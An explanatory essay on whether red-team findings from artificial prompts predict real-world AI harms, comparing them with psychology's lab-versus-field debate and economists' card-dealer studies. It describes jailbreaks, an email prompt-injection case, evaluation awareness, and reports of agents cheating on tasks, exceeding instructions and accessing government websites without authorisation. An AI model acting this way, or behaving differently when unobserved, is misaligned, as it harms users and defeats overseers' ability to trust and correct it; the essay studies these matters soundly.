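# Do red-team findings from artificial test prompts predict harms in real deployment?

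## What a red-team test measures and what it could predict

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its failures. The systems are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models that can use tools to browse the web, run code or send messages with little supervision. Developers red-team a model before they release it, and many people read the results as a forecast of what the model will do in deployment, when real people and organisations use it.

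Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, simulating break-ins to find weaknesses in an organisation's defences, and AI developers later took it up from them. That history still influences AI red-teaming. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of test prompts. They argue that people in the field still think of danger as a hostile person trying to break the system, and tend to overlook problems that ordinary users run into by accident.

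### Who tests, and how

Large developers have their own red teams. Microsoft's, set up in 2018, had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Outsiders do a growing part of the work. Four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) test OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring on the company's premises, under terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026).

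In the oldest method, a person writes a prompt, reads the reply and adapts the next prompt. Subject experts usually have no time limit, and they sometimes get a version of the model without its safeguards. Crowd workers and visitors to public hacking events have limited time. Feffer and colleagues found that this affects the findings, because people under time pressure return to failures that are easy to produce and may leave harder areas untested.

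A fixed prompt set is a list of requests that testers put to every model in the same form. AdvBench, from 2023, has about 500. Prompts in such sets are contrived, meaning that people wrote or selected them to provoke failures instead of sampling them from real use. A human or machine grader marks each reply, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that count as forbidden behaviour. The data company Scale AI ran a set of 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports violations on 44% of prompts for the leading open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) and under 16% for every closed model from the leading developers. Bullwinkel and colleagues would not call this red teaming, because a fixed list can only measure harms that its makers already had in mind, but the term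 is also used more broadly to include such tests.

In automated red-teaming, a program writes the prompts, often a second language model. Some methods instead use the target model's internals to calculate which string of characters will push it towards a forbidden reply. Automated methods can test far more prompts than people can, but they find only the failures that the grading software can detect.

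To test an agent, testers stage a scenario in a small artificial environment, such as a mailbox or a company network, where they give the agent a job and watch what it does. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security firm Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios of ordinary work and counts the runs in which the agent cheats to complete the task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of its runs. Other scenarios include an attacker. In one that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, an assistant summarises a user's email, and a scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to display a malicious link.

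Test results affect release decisions in several ways. Developers commonly publish them in a "system card" that accompanies the model. Many have also made what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call if-then commitments, which name in advance the safeguards a developer will apply if testing shows that a model has some dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives an example. The company concluded from its evaluations that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This put Astra at the "Critical" level of the company's framework, which required stronger safeguards for release.

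Test results now affect whether companies release new models. Later that month, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests of honesty about its own actions and asking permission before going beyond its task, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

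### Three things a test might predict

Somebody who asks whether red teaming predicts harm may have any of three harms in mind.

One kind of harm is a failure that an ordinary user encounters without trying to cause it, such as a wrong dose, an invented court case, or a bad answer to somebody in distress. To predict these failures, a test needs situations like the ones people actually bring, and prompts written to provoke a failure are unlikely to contain them.

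A red-team test could also predict whether a deliberate attacker will succeed. For this purpose, the test prompts hardly need to resemble everyday use, since an attacker looks for whatever works and discards the rest. But the testers need to use the methods and patience of real attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think that much research has not done this. Handwritten jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model do what its safety rules forbid) circulate on online forums far more widely than the machine-optimised strings that get so much academic attention. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently slipped past a machine-learning phishing detector. The pages' creators had cropped images, masked parts of them or stretched a logo.

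The last is misconduct by an agent acting on its own. The user gives it a legitimate job and the agent oversteps, as GPT-6.1 Astra did when it reached for outside tools without asking. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models in the week before it delayed Astra. The pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. Whether a staged scenario predicts such conduct depends on the agent's tools and permissions, the wording of the task, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two.

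Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, a model could refuse every jailbreak in a test set and still tell a parent the wrong dose of a medicine.

### Five claims of rising ambition

People also draw conclusions of very different strength from the same result.

The most modest claim a red-team finding can support is that a failure can happen. Microsoft's team tested a model that takes both images and text, and found that it usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity but often complied when the same kind of instruction was written across a picture. One reproducible case is enough to show that the failure is possible, even if the prompt is artificial, but it doesn't show whether anyone will ever send such a picture.

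A comparative claim is stronger, for example that model A is worse than model B, or that a new version is worse than the old one. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra rested on a claim of this kind. Comparisons can be correct even when the prompts are quite artificial, because a prompt set that exaggerates every model's failures by the same factor still ranks the models correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the prompts distort some models' results more than others', for instance because one developer trained its model on the test prompts, or because one model is better at recognizing a test.

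A red-team test might also be used to predict how often a failure will happen. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects to treating a failure rate as a property of the model, because the rate also depends on what threat the testers had in mind and how they elicited the behaviour, scored it and sampled their trials. Kaur also compared the wording of two well-known prompt sets with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This comparison shows only how far the prompts are from ordinary traffic. They might still be close to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check.

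Estimating the amount of harm also requires knowing what happens after the model fails. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises typically end as soon as harmful text appears. They rarely examine what a user could do with the text, or what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. They therefore rarely measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. A model that repeats information found in any library fails the test but may not add to the danger.

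The most ambitious claim is that the failure will not happen in deployment. Kaur argues that a test that finds no failures cannot establish this alone. All of a model's failures might lie among requests that testers almost never tried but users make all the time, so the test could find none even though many occur in deployment. Ruling this out requires a separate reason to think that the tested requests represent real ones, and enough trials for the absence of failures to be good evidence.

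Developers make claims near this end of the scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that expected harm from the known misalignment of its models (their tendency to act against their developers' or users' intentions) is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". The argument draws on test results, experience with earlier models, and experiments with training processes built to go wrong. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

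### Frequency, failure rate and damage

A simple formula shows what separates a failure rate in a test from an amount of harm in the world:

expected harm = the sum, over all situations, of (how common the situation is) × (failure rate in that situation) × (damage per failure)

A contrived test usually measures only how often a model gives a bad reply in a given situation. The testers chose the situation, so their results don't show how often it arises in deployment, and they stopped at the bad reply, so they did not observe the damage. If they picked the most provocative wording they could find, they measured the failure rate for that wording, which may be well above the rate for the situation as people usually present it.

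A hypothetical model has two weaknesses. It fails 20% of the time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations, and 0.1% of the time in another that arises once in 50.

| Situation | How common | Failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 2 |
| Common | 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 20 |

A red team would report the failure in the rare situation as the more serious one, because its rate is 200 times higher. But users would encounter the failure in the common situation ten times as often. A test of a few hundred prompts could easily miss it, since it occurs about once in a thousand tries.

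Severity can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the common failure is a slip that wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, and the rare one, which happens a tenth as often, is usable help with a poisoning. The rare weakness does more expected harm if each of its failures is more than ten times as damaging as each common one. If each is a thousand times as damaging, the rare weakness does a hundred times the expected harm. This is the best argument for testing improbable situations, but it depends on an estimate of damage that the test does not provide.

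The formula also shows how comparing models by their red-team results can mislead. Suppose a second model fails 5% of the time in the rare situation and 0.5% of the time in the common one. It looks four times safer than the first model on the red team's prompts, but it produces about 100 failures in a million conversations, compared with 22 for the first.

When attackers are involved, the first term, how common a situation is, is not fixed. People copy jailbreaks that work, so a high failure rate can make a situation more common, and a low count of attempts last month may not predict next month's count well. The damage term also depends on where the model is deployed. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patients' records in another.

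### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". More than 100 experts guided their synthesis, and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists. Test scores often overstate how useful a model will be at real work, and they can understate how much harm it will do.

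Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to three causes. First, many tests do not measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, a model can score well and still behave badly in use. In one study, researchers tuned models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, testers cannot think of everything. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round a model's safety training.

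Bengio and colleagues warn that when red teaming finds no risks, this does not show that the risks are low, and that results vary with the team's composition, its instructions and the number of rounds. Feffer and colleagues are more critical, saying that red teaming may be valuable inside a company but that offering it as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater". Kaur accepts the criticisms of current tests but rejects the conclusion that the tests are nearly worthless, arguing that each supports a specific set of claims and that one can often calculate which.

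Nearly everyone accepts that a reproduced failure proves the failure is possible, and that a clean run on 500 invented prompts does not prove a model safe. The disagreement is over whether tests can predict how models will rank in deployment, how often they will fail, and how much harm will result. Arguments about method can't settle this without cases where test results can be compared with what happened in deployment. Psychologists have been collecting such cases for decades in their debate over what they call ecological validity.

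## Psychology: when laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory

The term "ecological validity" comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who worked in the 1940s and 1950s on how people and animals judge things they cannot perceive directly. For example, the size of an object's image on the retina is an unreliable cue to the object's actual size, since a child nearby and an adult further off can cast images of the same height. Brunswik measured how good a cue is by its correlation, within a particular environment, with the thing it signals, and he called that correlation the cue's ecological validity. In this sense, the term does not refer to whether an experiment resembles everyday life.

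Brunswik had a separate idea about experiments, which he called representative design. Psychologists already knew that a claim about children in general requires a proper sample of children, and Brunswik applied the same logic to situations. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers first specify the conditions to which they want to generalise (the "target ecology"), and then sample stimuli, tasks and situations that represent those conditions. They can then use ordinary sampling theory to work out how far the result extends. By this standard, measuring a chatbot's failure rate in ordinary use requires prompts sampled from ordinary use.

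Later psychologists merged the two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean, roughly, that an experiment resembles real life and that its results therefore carry over. They still disagreed on a definition. In clinical neuropsychology, the term usually means how well a test predicts a patient's difficulties with daily tasks such as cooking or shopping. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used it to mean that subjects experience the environment as having the properties the investigator assumes it has. By his definition, an unfamiliar laboratory room is a good place to study how small children react to unfamiliar places but a bad place to study how they behave at home.

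Holleman and colleagues complain that people who use the looser term rarely say which features of the real world matter. They find the same fault in a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes over repeated trials. Mills, who preferred to observe animals in their normal surroundings, objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had "simply" called the boxes unnatural without pointing to any concrete feature that made them unfit. Holleman and colleagues say they still hear similar objections from colleagues and reviewers.

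They propose studying attention in people who are baking a cake, sitting in a waiting room or walking across a campus, and then looking for what these situations have in common, instead of studying "real-world" attention in general. This is hard for researchers, who often don't know in advance which features matter. But they seem right to demand more of critics, because calling a test artificial is a weak objection until somebody names the artificial feature and says how it would change the result.

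### The quarrel over memory research

The best-known dispute over artificial experiments began in 1978, when Ulric Neisser gave the opening address at a conference on practical aspects of memory. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, list three criticisms he made of a century of laboratory work. First, it had discovered little, and many of its established laws (people remember meaningful material better, and more study time helps) would be obvious to a kindergarten child. Second, it had neglected the questions people ask about memory, such as why they forget appointments or can't recall early childhood. Third, its materials, such as lists of unrelated words, had so few counterparts in everyday life that the findings were unlikely to generalise.

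In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) replied that a study can have a lifelike method without generalisable results, or the reverse. They illustrated this with a parable about an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members refuse to use test tubes and study rising dough in bakeries instead. Everyone would like a study to have both qualities, and nobody defends one with neither, so the disagreement is about studies with only one. Of these, Banaji and Crowder preferred studies with contrived methods and generalisable results.

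One of their examples is an experiment by Landauer and Bjork, who had people memorise made-up names shown briefly on a screen and varied the gaps between repetitions. Steadily lengthening the gaps improved later recall a great deal. The experiment doesn't resemble daily life, but anyone with names to learn can use the result. Another example starts from the laboratory finding that people can hold fewer words in immediate memory when the words take longer to say. Ellis and Hennelley noticed that Welsh names for digits take longer to say than English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower on the digit-memory part of intelligence tests but not on the other parts, and confirmed this in the field.

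Banaji and Crowder contrasted these with a study by Diges of people who had been in real traffic accidents or had witnessed them. Those with stronger stereotypes about drivers recalled fewer physical details of the accident. But Diges measured the stereotypes after the accident, which might have changed them, and had no way to know what each person had seen. Only 13 of 500 cases were usable. Banaji and Crowder argued that real situations vary enormously, so a result from one, with its uncontrolled features, may not hold in another. Similarly, records from one deployed chatbot describe one product and its users, and may not apply to another product.

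Kvavilashvili and Ellis think the reply was unfair because Banaji and Crowder chose their examples selectively and attacked a position that Neisser did not hold. Neisser had written in 1976 that the aim was not to end laboratory experiments but to study variables "that are ecologically important rather than those that are easily manageable". By 1988 he was also praising the renewed vigour of laboratory research. When the *American Psychologist* printed responses in 1991, Endel Tulving called the debate "little more than a tempest in the teapot", and most memory researchers treated the two approaches as complementary.

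The two sides are easier to reconcile than their rhetoric suggests, because Neisser's better argument was about which variables to study and Banaji and Crowder's was about how to study them. The Welsh example supports both. The principle came from laboratory research, but a field study was needed to show that it mattered to children's test scores.

### When artificiality is no fault

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) is more useful than either side's contribution to the memory dispute because it focuses on what an experimenter intends to conclude. External validity is how far a finding holds for people, settings and times other than those tested. Mook argued that many experimenters are not trying to generalise in this way, and described four cases in which an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable.

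- The experimenter wants to know whether something can happen, not whether it typically does.
- A theory predicts that something ought to happen in the laboratory, and the experiment tests the theory. Harry Harlow offered infant monkeys a wire "mother" with a rubber nipple and a cloth one warmed by a light bulb. No wild monkey faces this choice. But the monkeys' attachment to the cloth figure counted against the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them, and that theory was supposed to apply in the wild.
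- The effect appears even under unnatural conditions that ought to prevent it, which shows how strong it is.
- The experimenter wants conditions that have no counterpart in real life. Hermann Ebbinghaus's nonsense syllables, from the 1880s, fit here. Nobody needs to remember nonsense syllables, but they let Ebbinghaus study forgetting with material that meant almost nothing to the learner.

The third case is the most interesting for red teaming because its artificiality strengthens the conclusion. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that a task looks like a test, then deletes files it was told to leave alone. If recognising a test normally makes models more careful, this failure is more worrying than the same failure in a convincing scenario.

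None of the four cases supports a claim about how often something happens outside the laboratory. A discipline can also rely on these cases too heavily. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* (2023) uses Mook's distinction and accepts that both kinds of effect advance knowledge, but argues that social psychologists now devote too much of their research to effects that can be made to occur.

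### Two kinds of realism

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which an experiment can be realistic. It has mundane realism if the setting and materials look like those of everyday life. It has psychological realism if it sets off the same mental process that operates outside, whatever the setting looks like. (Some authors use "experimental realism" for a closely related idea, that participants find the situation involving and take it seriously.)

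A finding can hold outside the laboratory even when the experiment has very little mundane realism. In one early study of memory, Dallett and Wilcox had people learn word lists either with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights or outside it. People recalled the words best when they were tested in the condition in which they had learned them. Godden and Baddeley later found the same effect in scuba divers, who recalled words better in the setting where they had learned them, whether underwater or on land. The box experiment had evidently engaged an ordinary feature of memory.

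Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to harm another person, are the standard example of the same separation. W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a textbook chapter, says that few people ever receive such an order, but that the study helps explain why such things have happened. The chapter contrasts this with research on whether violent television makes children more aggressive immediately afterwards. The conclusion of that research is meant to apply directly to children watching television, so the programmes should resemble real ones and the aggression should be a kind that children might actually commit.

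Berkowitz and Donnerstein's *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argued that generalisation depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions, not on the setting's mundane realism (its resemblance to everyday life). If so, making a test look more realistic may not help. Red-teamers can fill a simulated mailbox with plausible names, dates and signatures, and an agent may still treat it as a test. A cruder scenario could predict behaviour in deployment better if the agent responds to it as it would to a real job. Economists have done much of the research on how people behave when they know they are being watched.

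### How often laboratory results hold up

Berkowitz and Donnerstein also insisted that whether laboratory results generalise is an empirical question. In 1999 Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman tried to answer it across many topics at once. They collected 21 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that reported separate averages for the laboratory and the field, which gave them 38 pairs of effects. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. By convention a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Laboratory and field effects correlated at *r* = .73, and they concluded that laboratory research was producing "truth, not triviality".

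Individual pairs were much less uniform:

| Topic | Laboratory *d* | Field *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence of weapons and aggression | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Media violence and aggression | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Gender and helping | −0.18 | 0.27 |

The weapons effect was nearly the same in the field, although the field average came from only five samples and its margin of error included zero. The effect of media violence was about half as large in the field. Small samples are unlikely to explain that gap, since each average drew on more than 550. Women helped somewhat more than men in the laboratory but less than men in the field.

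Other researchers cited the .73 correlation as a reason to expect their own new laboratory findings to generalise. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, tested whether it justified that expectation, using 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at .71, without one extreme pair, and .64 with it, but it varied widely by subfield. It was .89 in industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and .53 in social psychology. Without the workplace studies, the overall correlation fell to .55. The social psychology figure also depends heavily on excluding the extreme pair, as including it reduces the correlation to .29. In developmental psychology the correlation was negative, but it came from three pairs, and Jarrett (2012), in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*, rightly warns against concluding anything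 from so few.

The field effect had the opposite sign to the laboratory effect in 30 (14%) of the 215 comparisons that Mitchell could count. Two other pairs could not be counted because they included an effect of exactly zero. Of the 30 reversals, 21 came from social psychology and two from workplace psychology.

Large laboratory effects were the least likely to change sign in the field. Mitchell measured effects as correlations, where about .10 is small and .50 is large. Small effects changed sign 22.7% of the time, medium ones 6.1% and large ones 2.6%. This is partly because small effects are closer to zero. The gaps between laboratory and field results had a standard deviation of .18. A gap of that size is enough to reverse an effect of .10, but reversing an effect of .50 would take a gap nearly three times as large.

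It is unclear why workplace psychology did so well. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggested that its researchers aim for mundane realism and "try to bring the field into the lab", while social psychologists try to produce the same thoughts and feelings by different means. If so, this would count against Berkowitz and Donnerstein, but Mitchell's data do not test the suggestion. The journal article offers other possibilities. Workplace psychologists have long distrusted laboratory studies, so they may design theirs more carefully, or they may work mostly on effects that others have already shown to be robust. The results for leadership studies also fit poorly with any simple explanation based on the subfield's methods. In that area, meta-analyses by social psychologists showed a closer match between laboratory and field (.93) than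 those by workplace psychologists (.63), though both figures come from ten pairs or fewer.

### Why a high correlation can hide failures

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, whether or not the numbers are equal. A few bad misses lower it only slightly if the effects are spread widely. A correlation of .7 therefore doesn't mean that laboratory results are usually about right.

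Suppose five effects measure 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the laboratory, and −0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 in the field. The correlation is .88, higher than either of the overall figures above, although one of the five effects has reversed direction. If every field effect were half as large, the correlation would still be .88, but the laboratory results would greatly overstate most of the effects. The correlation would therefore be of little help to someone deciding whether to fund a programme based on one of the five effects.

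Mitchell's larger dataset shows the same thing. Laboratory and field effects differed by only .01 on average, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. But the differences had a standard deviation of .18, so the typical gap for a single topic was about as large as the average effect of .17.

The choice of topics probably also makes laboratory and field results appear to agree more than they generally do. These comparisons include only topics that researchers have studied often enough, both in the laboratory and outside it, for a meta-analysis. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman acknowledged that these would usually be successful lines of research. An effect that one team found and nobody could repeat is unlikely to be among them. The three researchers also pointed out that averaging over many studies removes their individual oddities, so the .73 describes how well the average of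 many experiments matches the average of many field studies. A single new experiment is likely to match field results less well, and a new set of red-team prompts, run once on one model, is more like a single experiment.

There are biases in the other direction. Errors in field studies lower the correlation even where the laboratory result is correct. Laboratory studies that recruit only college students leave out much of the ordinary variation between people, which can make a treatment's effect look larger than it would outside the laboratory. Nobody has worked out how these errors balance, so neither .73 nor .71 is a good estimate of the chance that a particular finding will hold.

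### Which claims need resemblance to the field

Mook asked what the experimenter wants to conclude. That question applies to any artificial test, and the answer determines how closely the test must resemble real-world conditions.

A test can show that a failure is possible without resembling deployment in any way. To explain why a failure happens, a test must trigger the process that causes it in deployment, but the test can still look as strange as Dallett and Wilcox's box. For instance, a tester who suspects that a model gives in to repeated pressure can study this with pointless requests, provided the model responds to pressure in the same way when the request matters.

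Comparisons need more evidence, because Mitchell's reversals show that the direction of a difference can change between settings, and small differences are the least trustworthy. These data cannot show whether anything similar holds for language models. If it does, a gap between 40% and 5% on artificial prompts would be decent evidence about which model is worse in use, but a gap between 12% and 10% would be very little.

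It is hard to estimate how often something happens without using Brunswik's representative design. The tester has to say which situations the estimate covers, then sample from them or at least weight the results by how common each situation is. For deliberate misuse, those situations are real attackers' attempts, which would be rare even in a perfect sample of ordinary conversations.

The claim that a failure will not happen in deployment is the hardest to support, because it requires both a broad sample and a model that behaves in the test as it would outside. Mook's third case implies that a failure is especially informative when the test conditions should have prevented it. By the reverse reasoning, good behaviour is weak evidence if the test conditions would have produced it anyway.

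## Economics: laboratory games and behaviour in markets and public life

Many economic experiments have people play small games for real money. In the dictator game, one player receives perhaps $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A selfish player would give nothing, but in the laboratory more than 60% of players usually give something. The average gift is about a fifth of the money. Some economists took such results as evidence that fairness and generosity matter a good deal in real markets and workplaces.

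Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, disputed this. They accepted that people care about others, but doubted that a laboratory can measure how much. In their model, a person chooses an action *a* to get the highest value of

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here W is the effect on the person's wealth and M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. The other terms are the money at stake (*v*), the strength of the social norm against the action (*n*) and how closely others scrutinise it (*s*). If neither option raises a moral concern, as in a choice between a share fund and a bond fund, M drops out and only wealth matters. If the more profitable choice is morally worse, scrutiny pushes people away from it. The model therefore predicts that closely watched laboratory experiments will usually err by making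 people look kinder than they would in an anonymous market.

### What changes outside the laboratory

Levitt and List thought that scrutiny, moral concerns, context, stakes and self-selection could each cause behaviour in the laboratory to differ from behaviour elsewhere. In AI testing, these factors apply most directly to the people who write the prompts, because a tester paid to attack a model has different motives from a criminal or a distressed user.

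Experimenters tested the effect of scrutiny with a dictator game. Under ordinary conditions, 22 of 48 players gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did, although Levitt and List note that two other teams' data cast doubt on this result. In another study, showing a pair of eyes on the computer screen raised the share of players who gave anything from 55% to 88%. Language models can also recognise that they are being tested, and scrutiny affects human testers too. A red-teamer whose employer reads the logs has no reason to hide what a prompt is for, whereas a criminal may disguise the purpose, spread a request over several accounts, or stop before the provider notices.

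Moral reluctance can differ between a test and real life. In a laboratory experiment on sharing a restaurant bill, students were reluctant to run up costs that others would have to pay, but students from the same population showed no such restraint in a real restaurant. Red-teamers can ask for a poison recipe without shame because it is part of their job. Most users would never ask for one, and somebody in despair might be too ashamed to describe the problem plainly and might only hint at it. Explicit test prompts can therefore miss how the same need would appear in a real conversation.

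Context includes what the experimenter controls, such as wording. Players of the same cooperation game betrayed each other at very different rates depending on whether the experimenter called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Context also includes players' experience outside the game. When researchers ran a game about contributing to a common fund in 15 small-scale societies, the Orma of Kenya recognised it as a *harambee*, a village collection for a road or school, and gave generously. An AI model's reply similarly depends on the product's instructions, the user's earlier messages and the available tools, and a bare test prompt leaves most of these out.

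The available options also affect behaviour. If the dictator can also take up to $10 from the other player, most of the generosity disappears. An agent scenario that allows only two ways to finish a job could distort results in the same way, because a real workplace usually offers a third, such as asking someone.

The evidence on whether higher stakes change behaviour is mixed. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the money, but another team found no difference between $10 and $40. A tester who fails to break a model loses little, whereas a fraudster might make a living from a working jailbreak but might also go to prison for using it. The potential income would make a real attacker more persistent than the tester, while the risk of prison would make them more cautious, so it is hard to predict whether a test overstates or understates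 the danger.

Laboratory experiments only study people who agree to take part. These are often students, and volunteers may be unusually eager to help. Similarly, people who join a public red-teaming event are probably more curious and technically able than most users, and less determined than professional criminals. They are also unlikely to behave like confused teenagers.

Levitt and List also point out that short experiments can miss later changes in behaviour. In one field experiment, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder for the first few hours, then no differently from other workers. A one-hour laboratory session would have recorded only the increase. Red-team conversations that end after a few turns would likewise miss any later change in a model's behaviour.

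### The card dealers

The most discussed test of these ideas is *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, 2006), a study of people who sell collectable sports cards at weekend shows. A card's value depends heavily on small differences in its condition, which dealers can judge but untrained buyers mostly can't. A dealer can therefore accept a high price and hand over a card in poor condition.

List first recruited dealers and customers for a standard laboratory game in a room beside the show floor. The buyer offered a price and requested a quality, and the dealer then chose what quality to supply. Better quality cost the dealer more but the buyer paid the same price regardless, so a selfish dealer would always supply the lowest quality. List then described the goods as baseball cards, and later had 30 dealers sell real cards face to face in an experimental market. Each of these dealers received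 one offer of $20 and one of $65.

In the last step, buyers made the same two offers to 50 dealers on the show floor who did not know about the experiment. A professional grading company then graded every card from the experimental market and the floor. List estimated how much extra value buyers received for each extra dollar they offered:

| Setting | Extra value per extra dollar |
| --- | --- |
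| Laboratory, abstract goods, one round | $1.10 |
| Laboratory, goods described as cards | $0.65 |
| Laboratory, real cards sold face to face | $0.45 |
| Show floor, all dealers | $0.21 |
| Show floor, local dealers | $0.31 |
| Show floor, non-local dealers | $0.01 |

The non-local dealers rarely attended shows in the area and had no shop or internet business, so they had little reputation to protect. In the laboratory they had behaved no differently from local dealers, but on the show floor they gave buyers almost nothing in return for a higher offer.

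Local dealers did reward generous buyers on the floor, and List used the introduction of professional grading to find out why. Until 2003 nobody graded collectable tickets professionally. His buyers purchased tickets before the grading company announced its service, between the announcement and the launch, and after the launch. Only the local dealers gave better tickets for more money, and only after the announcement. List concluded that concern for reputation explained their behaviour much more than kindness did, and that it affected their behaviour only when somebody could check the quality.

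Average quality in the experimental market was a good guide to how much better a card a higher price buys, at least for dealers as a whole, but it overstated how good the card would be on the floor. On a five-step scale, quality at the $20 price averaged 3.1 in the experimental market and 2.1 on the floor. At the $65 price, the averages were 4.1 and 3.2. Buyers therefore got cards about one grade worse on the floor at either price, but the difference between the two prices was about one grade in both settings.

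The table also suggests that observation was not the only cause. About three-quarters of the fall from $1.10 to $0.21 happened while dealers still knew they were in an experiment, as the game became more like a sale. List thought the changes within the laboratory mattered little, and he found no statistically significant difference between the abstract game and the version with cards. Still, a red team that removed every sign of a test but kept an abstract task might correct only part of the error.

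The ticket results suggest that testers could give an agent the same job twice, once where somebody will obviously check the work and once where nobody could. If the agent cuts corners only in the second case, tests with visible checking will overstate its honesty in deployment.

### Camerer's reanalysis

The economist Colin Camerer defended laboratory experiments in a 2011 reply to Levitt and List. Using List's data, he agreed that dealers supplied lower quality on the floor, but disputed that reciprocity (giving more to those who pay more) was weaker there. For the sales in which laboratory and floor matched most closely, he found that the differences were only marginally significant under some alternative statistical tests. In some floor conditions, reciprocity was stronger than in the laboratory. Camerer concluded that there was "no replicated evidence" that laboratory data in economics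 fail to generalise to the main features of field data when the experimenter deliberately matches the two settings.

List and Omar Al-Ubaydli replied to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*. They complained that he had excluded most of the data, including the ticket sales, and had used tests that economists rarely use. They also argued that strong reciprocity among local dealers did not count against List's conclusion, because dealers with a reputation to protect should reciprocate in both the laboratory and the market. In their view, the informative cases were dealers without a reputation and sales that nobody could verify.

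List and Al-Ubaydli have the better argument about which comparisons matter, since pooling local dealers with the others hides the effect the study was designed to detect. But Camerer was right to worry about the sample size, because the estimate for non-local dealers selling cards rests on 30 sales by 15 people. The lower quality on the floor is the firmest finding, and both sides accept it. The claim that kindness almost vanishes when dealers have no reputation to protect is plausible but less certain.

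Camerer's condition about matching also matters for interpreting the dispute. In a study of Dutch recreational fishermen, the task affected the results more than the location did. People cooperated little when the game involved actual fishing. When they played the same game in the laboratory and at the pond, the results were much the same. Changing the task produced different results.

### Cheating

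Cheating is the nearest human counterpart to the misconduct that testers look for in AI agents. The card dealers also provide some evidence about cheating, because many told buyers what grade a card would receive. In the laboratory market, dealers made such a claim in 10 of 60 sales, and all ten cards were at least as good as promised. On the show floor, they made a claim in 53 of 100 card sales and kept the promise in only 15, including 3 of the 26 in which non-local dealers made a claim. The laboratory sales alone would not have warned a buyer of this.

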